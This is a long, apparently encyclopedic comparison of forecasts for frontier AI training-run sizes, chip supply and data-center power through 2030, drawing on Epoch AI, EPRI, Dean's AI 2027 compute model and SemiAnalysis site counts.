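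The forecast also does not account for limits on power supply. EPRI and Epoch AI say it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, and that growth rates near the top of their range are less likely to be achievable. Their list of planned data centers supports the lower part of the range, with sites of 1 GW or more in 2026 and 2027 and sites of 2 to 5 GW by 2030. The list also includes Anthropic's prediction of a 5 GW run in 2028, which is far above the study's own range for that year.

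### Total AI capacity in the United States

To put single runs in context, the study also estimates the capacity of all AI data centers. It assumes 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. RAND, a research organization, estimated 10.7 GW at the beginning of that year. A count of chips gives a similar total. The Nvidia and Google chips in use in mid-2024 equaled about 4 million H100s, which would need 6 GW at 1,500 W each, and growth since then would bring the total to about 9 GW.

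The assumed American share of one half is less certain. The United States uses 45% of all data center electricity, but it had 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers. A 75% share would make every US figure 50% higher.

| Basis of the projection | Assumed growth a year | World in 2030 | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of installed Nvidia chips, less efficiency gains | 64% in capacity | 120 GW | 60 GW |
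| Aggressive expansion of chip production | 70% in capacity | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% in spending | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence forecast of the same investment | 5% in spending | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The first row uses the same kind of formula as the forecast for single runs. Computing power from Nvidia chips has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, and dividing by efficiency gains of 1.4 gives 1.64. The investment rows start from the $371 billion that the large cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centers in 2025. If half goes to chips that cost $30,000 to $40,000 and draw about 2 kW each, the full sum pays for about 10 GW of capacity. That is $37 billion per gigawatt, close to the $40 billion in the forum estimate for a trillion-dollar cluster.

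The investment projection of 100 GW worldwide is a little low by its own method. Adding 10 GW in 2025 and 40% more each year through 2029 gives about 120 GW. The larger uncertainty is whether companies will keep increasing their investment so fast, and the last row shows how much the projection depends on this. The study projects more than 50 GW in the United States if spending or chip production continues to grow quickly. EPRI and Epoch AI say that these projections are not robust evidence, particularly for the end of the decade.

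Forecasts for all data centers provide a rough check on forecasts for AI. At 15% growth a year, which the study treats as an aggressive scenario, total US capacity would rise from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and AI would have to account for nearly all of the increase. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected growth of 13% to 27% a year, to a total of 74 to 132 GW by 2028, which would leave more room for AI.

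In the study's figures, the power drawn by single training runs grows faster than the industry's total capacity, a trend that can't continue indefinitely. Grok 3's run drew 1.5% of an assumed world capacity of 10 GW. In 2030, a 9.5 GW run would draw almost 10% of 100 GW, and a 16 GW run would draw 16%. Aschenbrenner's forecast also has single runs growing faster than the industry, though with much larger numbers.

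### The trend in AI supercomputers

A second way to forecast the largest clusters is to measure existing ones. For Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers (April 2025), Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

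The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and power doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency, measured for whole data centers, rose by 34% a year, which supports the joint study's low case of 33%.

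The projection starts from xAI's Colossus in March 2025, by then a system of 200,000 chips.

| Date | Chips | H100e | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
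| June 2029 | 1.3 million | 8 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 million | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

Each H100e would need 450 W in 2030, less than half of Aschenbrenner's fixed 1 kW. The data center itself would add about $90 billion to the cost. Pilz and his co-authors think manufacturers could supply the 2 million chips, which would be between 1% and 27% of annual production in 2030. They consider a 2 GW system feasible in 2028. They regard power as the main obstacle to a 9 GW system, and power constraints might force companies to spread training across several sites.

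The supercomputer study's 9 GW is close to the joint study's central estimate of 9.5 GW, but this is partly a coincidence. The supercomputer study starts with a larger machine, applies a lower growth rate, and forecasts for June 2030, half a year later than the joint study. By that date, the joint study's central estimate would be about 15 GW.

The two studies also measure different things. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so a forecast of the largest system is not necessarily a forecast of the largest run. The sample also includes government computers for scientific research. Speed grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for company-owned systems and 1.9 for public ones, so extrapolating from companies alone would give higher figures for 2030.

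The projection assumes that runs will keep getting 40% longer each year, which would bring them to about 16 months in 2030. Pilz and his co-authors note that this is longer than optimal. The joint study corrected for this four months later by assuming slower growth in run length.

### The 2024 feasibility study

Both studies followed an August 2024 assessment by Epoch AI, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which has served as the reference point for training compute. It concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, the same factor Aschenbrenner had reached by a rougher method.

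Epoch AI's earlier power estimate begins with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s that drew about 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit training to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so a 2030 run would need about 200 times the power of Meta's, or about 6 GW. This is lower than the joint study's central estimate partly because it assumes that runs lengthen by 20% a year, the highest rate the joint study uses.

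The assessment then asked how much of each input would be available. It compared four possible limits:

| Limit | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site, 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across many US sites, 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

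Power is the first limit on the size of a training run, whether it uses one site or many. Epoch AI's estimate for a run across many sites started with 90 GW of US data center capacity in 2030, of which about 60 GW would serve purposes other than AI. Epoch AI guessed that the leading company would hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and could use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. If the same shares applied to the joint study's 50 GW, one company could use about 13 GW for a single run. This is more than the central forecast for the largest run but less than the top of the range.

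Distance between sites was a smaller problem. Chips in different places have to combine their results after each training step. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds per step to travel an 11,000 km fiber loop linking major US data centers, which would allow 240 million steps in a 300-day run. Epoch AI calculated that this would be enough for 6e31 FLOP, far more than the available power could support. The sites would need much more network capacity than a single current switch provides, but the extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

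Epoch AI estimated that a developer would need almost 20 million H100e for a training run of 2e29 FLOP. The supercomputer study projected the same number for its leading system of June 2030, a fifth of the 100 million in Situational Awareness. The low end of the estimated range for every limit except communication delays is below 2e29 FLOP, so the assessment supports calling such a run "likely" but not "certain". The assessment also left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

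### Epoch AI's later projections

A month after the joint study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1e29 FLOP to train, or 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in 2025. These figures aren't quite consistent, since 1,000 times Grok 3's roughly 4e26 FLOP would be 4e29. The training clusters would cost about $200 billion, in line with the supercomputer study, though Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says only "over $100B".

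The report forecasts that power demand for frontier AI will keep growing about 2.1 times a year, close to the historic baseline. It also presents tentative evidence that run lengths have stopped growing, at around two months for recent frontier models. If that continues, the joint study's assumption of 10% to 20% growth in run length was too high. With constant run length, compute growth of 4.2 times a year and efficiency growth of about 1.42 times a year, power would have to grow 3.0 times a year, from 80 MW to 18 GW in 2030. For power to grow only 2.1 times a year, compute would have to grow about 3 times a year instead of the 4 to 5 times that Epoch AI expects. After five years, the largest run would then have less than a fifth of the compute that the 4.2 trend implies.

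Epoch AI does not appear to have published a new range for the largest run of 2030 since then. However, *AI energy use*, a running list of its research, includes a January 2026 estimate that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The joint study had assumed 10 GW for that year, and at its faster growth rates capacity would not have reached 30 GW until 2027. From 30 GW, growth of 35% a year would bring the world total to about 100 GW by the end of 2029. The forecast for all AI data centers thus looks low, though this does not show that the largest single run will also exceed its forecast.

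In 2024, Epoch AI identified power as the first limit on the growth of training runs, but by December 2025 it was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. In September 2026 it found that the record for the IT power of a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, faster than the supercomputer trend and near the lower end of the joint study's range.

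## Chip supply modeling in AI 2027

Epoch AI and EPRI extrapolated from past training runs, whereas Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* starts with the factories that make AI chips. Dean estimated how many chips the world will have each year up to December 2027, what share of them the leading AI company will use, and how much of that share will go to training. Manufacturing capacity limits the first estimate, but the other two depend on one company's choices, which are much harder to predict from outside.

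### The world stock of AI chips

Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and will have 100 million by the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25 times a year. He splits this growth into chip efficiency, which grows 1.35 times a year, and chip production, which grows 1.65 times. Chip efficiency is computing speed per unit of chip area, which is different from hardware efficiency. Chip production is the total area of AI chips made.

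| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Computing speed made (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Spending on AI data centers | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power of all AI data centers | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

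The third row is the product of the first two. The stock is the sum of each year's output minus older chips, because Dean assumes a chip stays in use for about four years. His figure of 18 million H100e for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's count of more than 15 million (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, January 2026). But factories would have to make 60 million of the 100 million H100e in 2027 alone, so most of the growth comes in the forecast's last and least certain year.

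The efficiency rate continues a historical trend measured by Epoch AI, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to reach 6e15 FLOP/s per chip at 16 bits, six times the speed of an H100. A Rubin chip would have about 2.4 times the area of an H100, so its speed per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high, which is growth of 1.35 times a year over three years. In comments on LessWrong, where he posts as romeo, he attributed most of the trend to transistor density, which has grown about 1.25 times a year, and the rest to better chip design.

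To model production, Dean looked for the bottleneck in the supply chain. Factories make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its two most advanced families of production lines in 2023. That was enough for 70 million H100-sized chips, at 28 working chips per wafer, and AI used about 3% of this capacity. Some of the lines reportedly ran at 70% of capacity. AI chip makers could therefore expand for several years by using spare capacity, and Dean does not expect wafers to limit them before 2028.

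Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit chip supply up to 2027. Advanced packaging mounts a processor and its memory close together with very dense wiring, so data moves quickly between them. TSMC does most of this work. High-bandwidth memory consists of ordinary memory chips stacked on top of one another, which makes it much faster but difficult to manufacture. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, is the main supplier, and Micron and Samsung are catching up.

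Manufacturers expanded both packaging capacity and memory production by about 2.5 times in 2024. TSMC then planned to increase its packaging capacity 1.6 times a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected a similar rise in demand for its memory. Dean expected both companies to exceed these rates and double their output every year. He then divided this growth rate by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and the memory stacks are growing from 8 layers to 12 and 16. This gives growth of about 1.65 times a year for each.

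The most important number in the supply model, the growth rate of production, is a judgment, though one close to the companies' own plans. Recalculating the table from 2025 onward gives a stock of about 80 million H100e at the end of 2027 if production grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, and about 160 million if it doubles each year with no penalty for difficulty.

### The leading company's share

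Dean models chip owners and chip users separately. He estimated from reported costs that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024 and had about 460,000 by the end of the year, roughly 5% of the world total. Google had 21%, but he estimated that it used only about 30% of its chips to develop AGI. Much of the rest ran its recommendation systems.

| User | Share at the end of 2024 | Share at the end of 2027 |
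|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the leading company | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI development only | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, AGI development only | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI development only | 4% | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

OpenAI is used as an example of the leader. Dean writes that the projection could apply to any of the top one to three companies, and he puts each one's share at 15 to 20%. With a world stock of 100 million, the leader's fleet would be 15 to 20 million H100e, about 40 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, because the world stock grows tenfold and the leader's share fourfold.

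The rising share depends on growth in revenue and spending. Dean projects that the leading company's revenue will grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, while its annual computing costs rise from $6 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft and Amazon build aggressively because OpenAI and Anthropic bring them so much business. The leading company also starts building its own data centers in late 2026 and acquires 6% of the world's AI chips for about $90 billion. Smaller cloud companies and most other countries get fewer of the new chips.

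Some of these figures are inconsistent. Dean expects xAI to use only its own chips, yet he gives it 12% of the world's use and 9% of the world's ownership. The five largest American buyers added 3.25 million of the 5 million H100e made worldwide in 2024, and he projects that they will add 9.7 million of 11 million in 2025. That would leave only 1.3 million for China, Oracle, CoreWeave and every other buyer, which seems too few.

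The leading company's share of the chips matters more than these details, and it is harder to defend than the supply estimate. Plausible changes in chip production move the 2027 stock between about 80 and 160 million H100e, a factor of two. If the leader kept its 5% share, its fleet would be a quarter of the forecast size, even if the total stock matched Dean's estimate.

Dean assumes that a data center needs 1,000 W for each H100, 1,700 W for each Blackwell chip and 3,300 W for each Rubin chip, which is 550 W per H100e for Rubin. The leader's fleet would then draw about 10 GW at the end of 2027. All AI data centers would draw about 60 GW, including 50 GW in the United States, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The 10 GW is probably a little low for that many chips, because the power needed for a Blackwell chip is 2,090 W before cooling in Epoch AI's later model. It looks reasonable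 as a forecast of a company's size, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

### From a fleet to a training run

Dean estimates the compute used in a training run by first multiplying the world stock of AI chips during the months of training by the company's share and by the fraction of its fleet used for training. This gives the number of H100e in use, which is then multiplied by speed, utilization and time.

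In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company trains its Agent-2 model from April 2026 to March 2027. During that period the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The company uses 14% of them, or 5.3 million, and puts 36% of those, or 1.9 million, on training. At 1e15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, they provide 5.7e20 FLOP/s. Over eleven months (29 million seconds) this comes to 1.7e28 FLOP, which Dean rounds to 2e28.

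| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Share of fleet on training | H100e on training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 0.24M | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 0.65M | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 1.9M | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 2.3M | 1e28 more |
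| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 2.9M | 1e28 more |

Dean's table does not include the column of H100e on training, which is the product of the three columns before it. With 30% utilization, the same calculation reproduces all five of his totals after rounding. He uses other utilization rates elsewhere, including 40% in some charts and 20% for post-training.

These totals include both pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which developers improve the resulting model, largely by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Dean expects pre-training to take 40% of training compute in 2026, which would be about 8e27 FLOP of Agent-2's total. The computation can also be split between sites. Dean thought that OpenAI's chips were too scattered in 2024 for a run on much more than 100,000 H100s, and that the company would later try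 to spread its largest runs over two or three data centers.

The long training periods also keep the clusters small. At Dean's 2026 figure of 700 W per H100e, Agent-2's 1.9 million H100e need about 1.3 GW. A footnote in AI 2027 gives 150 days for a training run in the scenario. To reach 2e28 FLOP in 150 days, the company would need 5.1 million H100e, nearly its whole fleet at the time, and about 3.6 GW.

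Training compute grows about 20-fold from Agent-0 to Agent-2, and then growth almost stops. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 1e28 FLOP of post-training to the large model that the company trained in 2026, for a total of 4e28. The company trains no larger model from scratch in 2027, although its chip fleet keeps growing.

AI systems in the scenario take over AI research in 2027. By the end of the year, the company runs about 600,000 copies of its research models on 6% of its fleet. These copies produce more ideas than it has the computing power to test, so the share of the fleet that runs experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35%, while the share for training falls to 20%. Dean adds that the company would hesitate to copy its most valuable model to more data centers, where spies might steal it.

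Without this shift, the same chip supply would allow much larger runs. If the leader still put 40% of a fleet of 15 to 20 million H100e on training, it would have 6 to 8 million H100e for its next model. Eleven months of training at 30% utilization could then reach 5e28 to 7e28 FLOP by late 2028. Training runs therefore stop growing at the end of the table because of the plot of *AI 2027*, not because of a shortage of chips.

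### Which estimates depend on the scenario

Dean labels each part of his forecast by how well public evidence supports it. He calls the estimates of chip supply and of companies' shares "uncertain but informed" and largely independent of the scenario. He calls the division of the fleet among training, experiments and other uses "a best guess not an informed forecast". He labels the training runs, costs and power inconsistently. In the section on them he uses the "informed" label, but in the summary at the start of the forecast he groups them with the parts that depend on the scenario's rapid progress.

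The summary is right about the training runs, since every row of the table includes the guessed share for training. The supply estimate depends very little on the scenario. For 2027, Dean assumes that AI systems help design specialized chips, raising speed per unit of area to 2.4 times the H100's. Without this assumption, his trend would give 2.2 times the H100's speed per unit of area, and the year's output would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

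The word "informed" somewhat overstates the support for the estimates of companies' shares. The 2024 estimates come from reported purchases and costs. The 2027 estimates depend on the leader's revenue tripling every year, which Dean expects because AI agents will sell as "drop-in remote workers". A reader who doubts that such agents will be ready by 2027 has reason to lower the leader's 20 million H100e, but not the 100 million total.

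### The timing of Nvidia's Rubin chips

The supply estimate also assumes that Rubin chips replace Blackwell chips quickly. Nvidia published more details about Rubin at its 2025 developer conference, and Dean notes that the forecast did not yet include them.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Rubin systems would arrive too late, a year and a half to two years after Blackwell systems. Companies would start training on them in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027. Until then, the largest training systems would be Blackwell clusters such as the one in Abilene, with 400,000 to 500,000 chips and about 1 GW of power, which could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP.

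From this the commenter predicted at most 1e28 FLOP for a late-2026 model, even with 2 GW of Blackwell chips, and 1e28 to 4e28 FLOP for a late-2027 model. The upper ends of these predictions roughly match Agent-2 and Agent-4. But for several months between the two generations, the leading company would have less computing power than Dean projects. It would also have a reason to buy slowly, because Nvidia planned to follow Rubin within about a year with Rubin Ultra, which has twice as many processors per chip.

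Dean largely agreed in his reply. He had assumed about the same twofold gain from Blackwell to Rubin, for equal chip area, as the commenter. His forecast already had Rubin coming into use in early 2027 and included an early version of Agent-2 at 1e28 FLOP in late 2026. He had not known about Rubin Ultra when he wrote the forecast, but he thought that by 2027 the company would need chips for experiments and automated researchers too urgently to wait for it.

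That last point works only inside the scenario. A company without automated researchers could well decide to wait for the better chip.

Dean's supply estimate depends on how soon factories make Rubin chips in volume. Per unit of area, Blackwell is 1.25 times as fast as an H100, since it has 2.5 times the speed and twice the area, and Rubin is 2.5 times as fast. For the average to reach 1.64 in 2026, Rubin would have to make up almost a third of the chip area produced that year, and in 2027 it would have to make up more than 90%. If Rubin were late, and factories made only Blackwell chips in 2026 and equal areas of both in 2027, the world stock at the end of 2027 would be a little over 80 million H100e, perhaps a fifth less than Dean's estimate. This calculation treats every chip as Nvidia's, and efficient chips from Google and others could make up some of the difference.

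In a forum discussion of the scenario, one participant calculated that five gigawatts of Rubin chips would cost about $150 billion and that a company with these chips running by early 2027 could train a model with 5e28 FLOP that year. Investors might pay for this if OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year, but he called it "borderline implausible" because Nvidia's suppliers would have had to expand their factories well before anyone placed the order. He thought 0.5 to 2 GW of Rubin chips by early 2027 and a model trained with about 2e28 FLOP were more likely. Another participant doubted that investors would provide $100 billion if the next model disappointed them.

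### An extension to 2030

Dean expected chip production to grow around 1.25 times a year after 2027, down from 1.65, because wafers would become the limit. His numbers support a slowdown around then. If TSMC expands its advanced lines by 15% a year, as he assumes, AI chips would take about 20% of their capacity in 2027. If chip production kept growing 1.65 times a year, AI chips would need about 60% in 2030, and TSMC would have to turn away many of its customers for phone and computer chips. At 1.25 times a year, the share would rise only to about 26%.

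The following extension is this reference's own calculation. It multiplies production growth of 1.25 by the existing trend of 1.35 in chip efficiency, so yearly output grows by a factor of about 1.69. It keeps Dean's four-year chip life and the leader's share of 15 to 20%.

| Year | Made during the year (H100e) | World stock at year end (H100e) | Leader's fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (Dean) | 60M | 100M | 15–20M |
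| 2028 | 101M | 200M | 30–39M |
| 2029 | 171M | 360M | 54–71M |
| 2030 | 288M | 620M | 93–124M |

By the end of 2030 the world would have roughly 600 million H100e, and the leading company would have 90 to 125 million. Situational Awareness forecasts a similar number, 100 million, but in a single training cluster rather than a company's whole fleet. If the leader used 20 to 40% of its fleet for training, as in Dean's table, it would have 19 to 50 million H100e for its largest runs.

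The result is sensitive to the growth rates. Dean later wrote in forum comments that his best guess for long-run growth was 1.3x for production and 1.2x for chip efficiency, or 1.56x combined. At those rates, the world would have 530 million H100e in 2030, and the leader would have 79 to 105 million. If production growth did not slow at all, the world would have about 1.15 billion.

The simplest assumption is that the leader's share of the world's chips stays constant. That share can't keep growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, because it would reach about two thirds in 2030. Dean also expects this growth to end once the leading companies use most of the chips available to them.

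Converting the extension to power also requires an assumption about chip efficiency. Dean uses a trend in which computation per watt grows 1.26 times a year. If that trend continued from his 550 W per H100e in 2027, a new chip would need 275 W per H100e in 2030. All AI data centers would then draw about 215 GW, the leader's fleet 32 to 43 GW, and the chips it uses for training 6 to 17 GW.

### Europe 2031 and later revisions

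Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) extended the same supply model for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race. In their *Compute Forecast*, last updated in June 2026, they expect the world's AI data centers to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. They attribute the slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on wafers. This is a more specific form of the wafer limit that Dean expected.

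AI 2027 checks its forecast total against the expected number of EUV lithography machines. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. In theory, these could make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI data centers from 2026 onward. Chip makers also need the machines for other products, but if half of the capacity went to AI, it would yield chips for 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast.

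According to Juijn and colleagues, the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, estimated 435 GW for 2030 in an April 2025 spreadsheet, twice the 215 GW of the extension above. Reaching 435 GW from Dean's 62 GW in 2027 would require power to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, which is hard to reconcile with production growing by a factor of 1.25. Without the slowdown, the extension would give about 380 GW, so the project probably assumed that production would slow later or less.

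The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 compute forecast gives the new figure as 300 GW worldwide by 2030. The published version mentions only "forthcoming work" with slower growth, so the 300 GW figure should be read as provisional.

Even after this cut, the total in gigawatts is higher than in the extension, but it grows more slowly. It rises tenfold, from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 300 GW in 2030, while the extension grows 14-fold from the 15 GW that Dean projected for 2025. The two forecasts can still describe a similar number of chips. If 620 million H100e drew 300 GW, each would need about 480 W, a little less than Dean's figure for new chips in 2027. The difference in power comes from the starting point and from how much chips improve per watt, so the forecasts disagree less about chip supply than about power.

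The AI Futures Project has also moved the scenario's timing later. *AI 2040* (2026) recommends how governments should slow AI development and says that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2030 without a slowdown. In Dean's forecast it arrives in the last quarter of 2027. He has not published a new table of training runs to match the later date. With automated research starting later, companies would have less reason to move chips from training to experiments in 2027, and their largest runs would probably keep growing past Agent-2.

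## Site-by-site counts by SemiAnalysis

Dean's forecast counts chips as they leave the factories, while SemiAnalysis tracks individual data centers from land purchase to chip installation and adds up their critical IT power. It then compares the total with the power needed for the chip shipments it forecasts. This gives it better physical evidence for the next two or three years than the other forecasters have. Its public figures include new data centers in the United States through 2030, but not the size of a single training run in that year.

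### From permits to working chips

SemiAnalysis described the method in March 2024, in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, by Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024). That study covered more than 3,500 data centers in North America and took regional totals for the rest of the world from another research firm. On the product page for SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the firm lists the evidence its analysts use at each stage of construction:

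| Stage | Evidence | What analysts learn |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Property records, permit applications | Who plans to build, and where |
| Ground broken | Frequent satellite images, compared by software | Whether construction has started |
| Shell and fit-out | Images of the roof, backup generators and cooling equipment | How much power the design allows |
| Energized | Utility filings, power data from public-records requests | Whether electricity has arrived |
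| Live IT load | Estimates of installed chips | How much of the capacity is in use |

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a data center can support, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In September 2025, a developer in New Jersey claimed that a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius was about to be finished. Satellite images showed only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the building was completed in January or February 2026.

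SemiAnalysis estimates how much power AI chips will need by forecasting shipments of each type and multiplying them by the power each chip needs with its supporting equipment. In the 2024 study, each H100 needed 1,389 W, so a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 28.4 MW of critical IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, the cluster's peak facility power would be about 36 MW, but it would draw an average of 28 to 29 MW from the grid because the equipment rarely runs at full power.

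SemiAnalysis compares its estimates of chip shipments and data center capacity by company and by region to find out whether power, buildings or chip production will limit growth. If a company appears to have ordered more chips than its buildings can power, either some chips will have to wait or the shipment estimate is too high. In 2024 SemiAnalysis thought data centers were the limit. By March 2026 its founder, Dylan Patel, was arguing that the long-run limit is chipmaking, especially the supply of EUV machines.

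### Published capacity figures

| Date | What it counts | Forecast | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | All data centers worldwide | 96 GW in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023 | Critical IT |
| March 2024 | AI's part of that total | About 40 GW in 2026 | Critical IT |
| March 2026 | New US capacity in 2026 | About 20 GW | Probably critical IT |
| June 2026 | New US data centers per year | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 | Probably facility |
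| About August 2026 | New AI capacity worldwide per year | 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, about 70 GW in 2028, 90–100 GW in 2029 | Not stated |

The 2024 totals came from chip shipments, not from the site count. Patel and colleagues warned that construction would not keep up smoothly with demand. They expected AI to need more than 10 GW by early 2025, which agrees with RAND's estimate of 10.7 GW. Their figure for 2026 now looks low, because Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, and another 30 GW during 2026 would bring the total to about 60 GW. The two sources may measure power differently, however.

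The study also expected data centers to use 4.5% of the world's electricity in 2030. Based on its own number for world generation, that is about 1,500 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of 170 GW. This includes every kind of data center, so it is a poor guide to AI's power use and can't be used to estimate the size of a single cluster.

The 20 GW figure for 2026 comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel spoke only of added capacity. The label "critical IT" comes from a listener's notes, Kandek's *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (2026).

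*US Grid Constraints* by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) gives the only recent figure that reaches 2030, a US buildout of "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These are almost certainly yearly additions, because the same article forecasts that data centers will buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029, which would make no sense if they were adding only 84 GW in five years. If the yearly additions rose evenly, they would total about 260 GW from 2026 through 2030. For comparison, The Information reports that banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs project a little over 100 GW of US AI capacity by 2030, while RAND and others project more than 300 GW.

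The 84 GW could be critical IT power or facility power. The article calls it gross power demand, and SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*, one of the article's sources, adjusts IT capacity for PUE and for the reserve that grids must hold. That suggests facility power or slightly more. But at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3, the 20 GW of critical IT power from the March interview would be 22 to 26 GW of facility power, and the article gives 21 GW, which is below that range. The resulting uncertainty of 10 to 30% is small compared with the other doubts about 2030.

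In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel treated 80 GW as the upper bound for worldwide additions in 2028 and agreed with the host that the world would have more than 200 GW by the end of that year. His additions for 2026 to 2028 total 150 GW, so reaching 200 GW would require at least 50 GW at the start of 2026, much more than Epoch AI's 30 GW.

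Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 GW of capacity and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both will end the year above 5 GW. He expects the two companies to take 40 to 50% of the capacity added in 2027, or 20 to 25 GW. His interviewer calculated that if both kept tripling their capacity every year, each would have about 54 GW by the end of 2028. Patel called a combined 100 GW very aggressive, because the two would have to outbid everyone else for 70 to 80% of the capacity added in 2028.

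These figures are for fleets, and a single training run can be much smaller. In the interview, Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's pre-training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 MW for about two months, when the leading companies had around 2 GW each. He says such companies use about half their computing power for research, 40% for inference and only 10% to develop the models they release. He expects the share for training to rise as AI systems automate more of the research. He gives no figure for the largest run of 2030, and neither do the other public SemiAnalysis forecasts. SemiAnalysis clients can see how much of each building OpenAI and Anthropic use for training, but that isn't the size of a single run.

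### What outsiders can check

SemiAnalysis shows its full model only to paying clients. The free parts of its articles contain totals, charts and individual cases. Readers can compare a case with permits or company reports, but they can't see which sites make up the 84 GW, how likely SemiAnalysis thinks each one is, or how much of the figure comes from chip forecasts. The firm says it does not disclose all its methods.

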